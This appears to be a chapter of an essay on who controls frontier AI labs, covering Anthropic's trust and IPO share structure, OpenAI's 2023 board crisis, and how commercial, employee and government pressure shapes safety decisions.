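The trust has five seats, and the trustees choose their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. In October 2026 the other members were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, which removes the most obvious reason for them to side with investors. But the blogger Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body (*Anthropic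 Files Its S-1*, 2026). The four trustees' careers support his view, although expert advisers could supply some of the missing knowledge of AI safety.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, presumes that this notice gives the trust time to act through its directors. To delay a release, the trustees would have to persuade or replace those directors.

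The trust's majority on the board is less secure than it appears. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting, describes a check on the trust's power over one of its four directors. If the trust appoints that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. In practice, the trust controls three seats, the founders control three, and employees may decide the seventh. This appears to be what Mowshowitz means when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

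Leaving board seats empty also weakens the trust. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors it had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and by late October the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, even though the trust had the right to choose a majority. Under the charter that loops examined in early October, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

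Stockholders may also be able to abolish the trust. *Fortune* reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors had the power to terminate it. The older post *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had criticized Anthropic for leaving the details unclear. loops found no such power in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. If the supermajority includes the founders' special share, the trust's survival depends largely on the people it is supposed to check. Outside investors can't end it without the founders, who hold 50.1 percent of the votes, and the founders would need some support from other stockholders.

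Few people can hold the trustees to the trust's rules. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* quotes the trust's lawyers as saying that the company can enforce the agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The post describes an initial suspicion that this was a loophole, and an independent person's explanation that such provisions are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trust breaks its rules. The list of those who can enforce the agreement does not include outsiders who might be harmed by the company's decisions.

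### The founders and the stock market

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Public investors bought at $83 a share, and the price closed at $88.91 the next day. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that the PBC duty might lead some investors to pay less for the stock. Some may have done so, but the duty did not prevent a very large sale.

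The buyers of these shares can't outvote the founders. If most of the co-founders agree, their Class F share decides general stockholder votes and elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. If they can't agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven co-founders still at the company, while the trust's share has no expiration date. Once the Class F share is gone, the board would divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow down a takeover.

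This protects the mission from impatient investors but not from the founders. Each of them owned about 240 million ordinary shares at the time of the filing, worth about $21 billion at the closing price on November 20. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would still leave each with more than $4 billion. A more serious risk is that they come to see growth as the mission, as the owners of Compartamos did. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Founders who believed that would have a mission-based reason to release the model early, and the structure gives them more power than anyone else to do so.

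In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no when profit and responsibility conflict. At Anthropic, saying no would require a majority of the board, and the trust could form one only if it filled all the seats it controls and the directors it appointed agreed.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Other labs have abandoned similar protections or never obtained them. Google bought DeepMind, a British AI lab, in 2014. The lab's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, as The Wall Street Journal reported at the time. Musk founded xAI as a Nevada public benefit corporation in 2023. CNBC later reported that the company had dropped that status by May 2024, and it now belongs to SpaceX, his rocket company. In both cases, the owners had control over the lab's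 legal structure. OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder than at either lab for investors alone to undo their structures.

### Votes, vetoes and mentions

Assigning an institutional logic to each device is an interpretation, because the theory does not appear in the sources on these structures. OpenAI's profit cap limited how much money people following the market logic could collect, but left decisions to the nonprofit's board. The board's authority came from commitment to a charter, which is closest to the community logic in the 2012 grid. The Foundation still has that authority because it appoints the company's directors. The safety committee gives the professional logic a veto over releases, provided that its members judge models as competent specialists would. The state can veto changes to the agreement through the attorneys general.

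Directors of a PBC have to consider the people their company affects, but those people can't vote or sue to enforce this duty unless they also own stock. Anthropic's trust can support the mission through the directors it chooses, but it can't veto a particular model. The founders' share carries the largest vote, which fits the corporate logic, although the founders might use that vote for the mission. Employees vote on at most one board seat, and they could do so as professionals, as members of a community or as stockholders.

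The legal structures of both labs give the market logic little formal weight. Microsoft owns 27 percent of OpenAI but does not appoint a director, and Anthropic's public investors can all vote the same way and still lose. Investors in both companies still have influence because they can sell their shares or decline to buy more, and both companies will need more money.

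## How commercial pressure reaches decisions inside AI companies

Commercial pressure can reach an AI lab's decisions without a shareholder vote. A lab gets its computing power from a few very large companies, and its researchers could work for a competitor within days. If enough of these suppliers and researchers refuse to go along with a decision, the people who made it may have to reverse it, even if they had the legal authority to make it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman, then agreed to reinstate him days later after most of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

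### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. On Friday, November 17, the other four dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do this, and investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

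Executives and investors spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back, but on Sunday night the board appointed another interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and it offered jobs to OpenAI's other employees. On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. According to the letter, the board had told executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". By late Tuesday the board had agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

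The directors could not choose to have no company rather than a dangerous one, though a charity that exists to benefit humanity could in principle prefer that. If they had held out, the researchers would have taken their knowledge to Microsoft, which had no charter to benefit humanity, so even a director who cared only about the mission had a reason to give in.

The crisis is better evidence of who had power than of which logic they followed. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or finances. Employees may have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, or because the board would not explain itself. They also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt an upcoming sale of some of their shares to outside investors.

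### Superstakeholders

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) bases its general argument about financial pressure on a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales of why listed companies tend to shed their social commitments. If a bidder offers a high price for a company and plans to raise profits by polluting, each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution sell. Boards foresee this and choose the profitable, polluting policy themselves. The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did.

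The chapter argues that the labs guarded against the wrong people. Employees and suppliers on fixed pay usually want a company to be stable, because they lose their jobs or go unpaid if it fails and gain little if it does very well. Startups can't afford to pay scarce researchers and cloud providers entirely in cash, so they also give them a share of future profits. These employees and suppliers, whom the chapter calls superstakeholders, then want the same large gains as shareholders, but they can also stop the company from operating. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

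One remedy would be to pay employees more shares if the lab meets safety goals and avoids accidents. According to the chapter, this has two problems. A board that has already drifted from the mission could measure safety too generously. Such awards also usually pay out after about three years, while the harm from today's research may appear much later. Another remedy is to raise cash by selling bonds that the lab need not repay if it keeps to its mission, but few investors would buy them in the amounts an AI lab needs.

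Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made the argument easier to test. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, puts the combined holdings of its 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculates the total by multiplying about 2.8 billion shares promised through options and stock units by the offer price of $83. Subtracting what employees pay to exercise their options would lower the total by only about $5 billion, since they pay an average of $2.91 a share, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. The $44 million average is more misleading, because an estimate that Cameron cites has up to 2,800 employees holding more than $10 million, which leaves nearly half of them below that.

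If a two-month delay for safety tests took 5 percent off the share price, the average employee would lose about $2.2 million on paper, which is a strong reason to want the model released. But the listing also makes employees more independent, because they can sell their shares. Someone who has already sold $4 million of stock can afford to resign over a release. Fore reports that non-founders could sell up to 10 percent on the first day and another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. OpenAI's staff had few such chances to sell before their crisis.

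Anthropic seems aware of the problem. Three months before the listing, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported that the company had asked job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. However, a candidate can easily guess the right answer.

Five days after the shares began trading, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) provided better evidence against a purely financial reading. It drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees at both labs no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think further work could fix the problem, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. Many of these employees presumably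 own shares that would rise with a successful launch, so they appear to be judging the models as specialists, by the professional logic, against their own financial interest.

The report cannot show how many employees hold this view, or whether they would threaten to leave over it. A lab also loses less than it might seem by keeping a model internal, since its researchers can still use it to build the next one. But employees with stock have forced a company to give up business before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze military drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Employees do have the power that the superstakeholder argument attributes to them, but they may not use it in the way the argument predicts.

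### Launch dates, metrics and reorganizations

Open revolts are rare, and most commercial pressure works through office routine. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who had taken on responsibility for ethics at large technology companies. Their job was to bring outside criticism of the industry into firms still guided by the industry's beliefs: that talented people deserve to decide, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market rewards the best solutions. At their meetings, they repeatedly discussed how to include some measure of ethics in annual staff reviews, because their colleagues were rewarded for revenue, launches and clicks. One of them said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. On that view, a company will spend on ethics as it does on insurance, only as much as the risk seems to justify.

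*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examined how products get made, drawing on 25 interviews, mostly with people working on AI ethics, and about 40 hours of observation at industry talks, conferences and webinars. Product teams were usually friendly to ethics workers but consulted them late, often after training a model and shortly before its release. Any serious objection could then delay a launch that executives had scheduled with investors' expectations in mind.

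Metrics made it harder for such objections to succeed. An intern at a company that measured success by user engagement had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by restraining it. He never saw anyone produce such evidence. The intern also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganizing its teams. Ethics workers had little formal authority and relied on personal relationships, so with each reorganization they could lose allies they had spent months winning over.

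The result was decoupling. The companies published principles and hired people to apply them, but their work only occasionally changed products. This didn't require anyone to be dishonest or to decide against ethics. In Ocasio's terms, launch dates and revenue targets were always on the agenda, while ethics was added only when someone took a personal risk to raise it.

Many ethics workers adapted by making their case in business terms. One told Ali and colleagues that she rarely said "fairness" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, found the same tactic in 26 interviews. They report that ethics workers could win changes that improved quality or prepared the company for regulation, but struggled with concerns that did neither. A safety tester who can argue only from product quality would have trouble making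 a case about a danger that customers would never notice.

These are earlier studies of technology companies in general, and the people who agreed to talk may not be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Comparable academic studies of the frontier labs are still scarce, so much of the evidence comes from journalism. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests were done. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful. This account closely resembles what Ali and colleagues describe. The problem with metrics may be less severe at a frontier lab, because tests for dangerous capabilities produce numbers and the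 researchers who run them have more standing than most ethics workers did.

### Hybrid or hijacked?

Late tests and missed objections could mean that a company's safety commitments are sincere but weak, or that they are mainly for show. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, offer a way to tell the difference. Their subject is alignment, the work of making AI systems behave according to chosen values. An analyst following their method takes five steps:

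1. Identify the logics behind choices such as who rates a model's answers and which principles its developers train it to follow.
2. Work out how those logics relate to one another.
3. Ask how the finished system might disturb another field, such as higher education.
4. Examine how the organization responds to pressure from outside logics.
5. Trace the harms that each logic tends to produce, such as job insecurity from the market logic.

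The second step separates a true hybrid, in which each logic shapes decisions, from a hijacked logic, whose language people use to persuade others while basing their decisions on another logic. Sarkar and Faik first exclude decisions in which the weaker logic could not have mattered, for instance because a law had already settled the question. They then look for three signs of a hybrid: the weaker logic lasts, it shapes core practices such as evaluation and accountability, and the organization has a working way to settle conflicts between the logics.

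Sarkar and Faik's hypothetical example shows how easily an organization could qualify as a hybrid. A university buys an AI tutoring system while its internal plans mention savings on graduate students' labor. Sarkar and Faik classify its professional and market logics as a hybrid, partly because the contract with the supplier is long. But a long contract only shows that the purchase will last, which doesn't mean the university will maintain its teaching standards. Evidence of a hybrid is more convincing when it comes from decisions in which the organization gave something up to follow the weaker logic.

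OpenAI and Anthropic have both made such decisions, though this is an interpretation, since Sarkar and Faik do not apply the test to these cases. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and in July 2025 it postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, citing the need for more safety tests. Anthropic had a chatbot ready in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and held it back partly for fear of starting a race. In April 2026 it restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organizations because of the model's skill at finding security flaws in software. Safety may not have been the only motive, since a limited release also saves scarce computing power and advertises how capable a model is.

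Anthropic and OpenAI have both weakened their firmest safety promises, though concern for safety has lasted at both companies. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped the unconditional version of that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind only itself while competitors raced ahead. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both safety policies now refer to competition. The argument for these changes is reasonable, since a pause by one lab might only give the lead to a less careful one, but it lets the least careful competitor influence everyone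 else's standards.

The evidence on core practices is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both test major models for dangerous capabilities, and in 2025 both added protections against biological misuse before establishing that a new model needed them. Yet OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without its usual safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. In May, days before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered some insiders who might steal the model.

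OpenAI's safety teams have been unstable. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI, but it dissolved the team the following May. Fortune reported that the team never received that share. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, left for Anthropic and said safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI also disbanded a team preparing for AGI in October 2024 and one responsible for its mission in February 2026. It moved many members to other teams, which could spread the disbanded teams' concerns through the company or leave nobody in charge of those concerns. Anthropic has had fewer public upheavals, but Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

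Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shown that it can reliably decide against its own commercial interest when a conflict arises. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board to approve releases, but The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval. OpenAI's present safety committee can stop a release, and Anthropic's trust can choose directors who might do so, but neither body is publicly known to have overruled management on a launch. Anthropic's policy gives much of the responsibility to a designated officer, and in 2024 the company gave that job to Kaplan. He may judge fairly, but as a co-founder with a very large stake, he has a financial interest in the outcome.

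Safety has slowed both labs and probably reduced their revenue, so on this record it goes too far to call it a hijacked logic at either one. The labs look more like hybrids in which safety prevails when the delay or lost revenue is moderate. It is unknown whether safety would prevail if a delay threatened a lab's place at the frontier, and the changes to both labs' policies are a reason to doubt it.

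### Mission wording as evidence

Published language is much easier to study than decisions. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) analyzed 424 articles on OpenAI's website and a set of its research publications, from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 of the articles used "ethics" or a related word. Mentions of "safe" and "safety" rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a narrower, more technical idea of safety, and they see significant ethics-washing.

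The counts support the first conclusion better than the second. They are raw yearly totals, so they also rise when OpenAI publishes more. They can also combine different meanings of the same word. "Policy", for example, peaked in 2017 because it is a technical term in machine learning. And how often a company uses the word "ethics" is not a reliable measure of how much care it takes.

The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings has legal weight, because the American tax authority can use it to judge whether a nonprofit deserves its exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the filings for 2016 to 2024. The filing for 2022 added the word "safely", making the mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". The filing for 2024 cut the statement to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The cut removed "safely", an older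 reference to developing safe AI, and the claim that OpenAI was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

So the word disappeared from the filing for the same year in which talk of safety on the website peaked. Someone who read only the filing could reach the opposite conclusion from someone who read only the website. The removal of the phrase about financial return may be more informative, since investors were by then asking OpenAI to lift its profit cap.

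### Military work and the logic of the state

Governments also put pressure on the labs, both as customers and as authorities. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and that November Anthropic began offering its models to American defense and intelligence agencies through the contractor Palantir. Each won a defense contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, OpenAI in June and Anthropic in July. Market logic explains the interest in contracts, but leaders at both labs also appeal to the state's logic when they argue that democracies need to stay ahead in AI. In early 2026, the defense department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department argued that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the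 military uses its tools. In late February it moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. The refusal put revenue at risk, which counts against the view that Anthropic's principles are only for show. However, it also won the company many new customers, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days.
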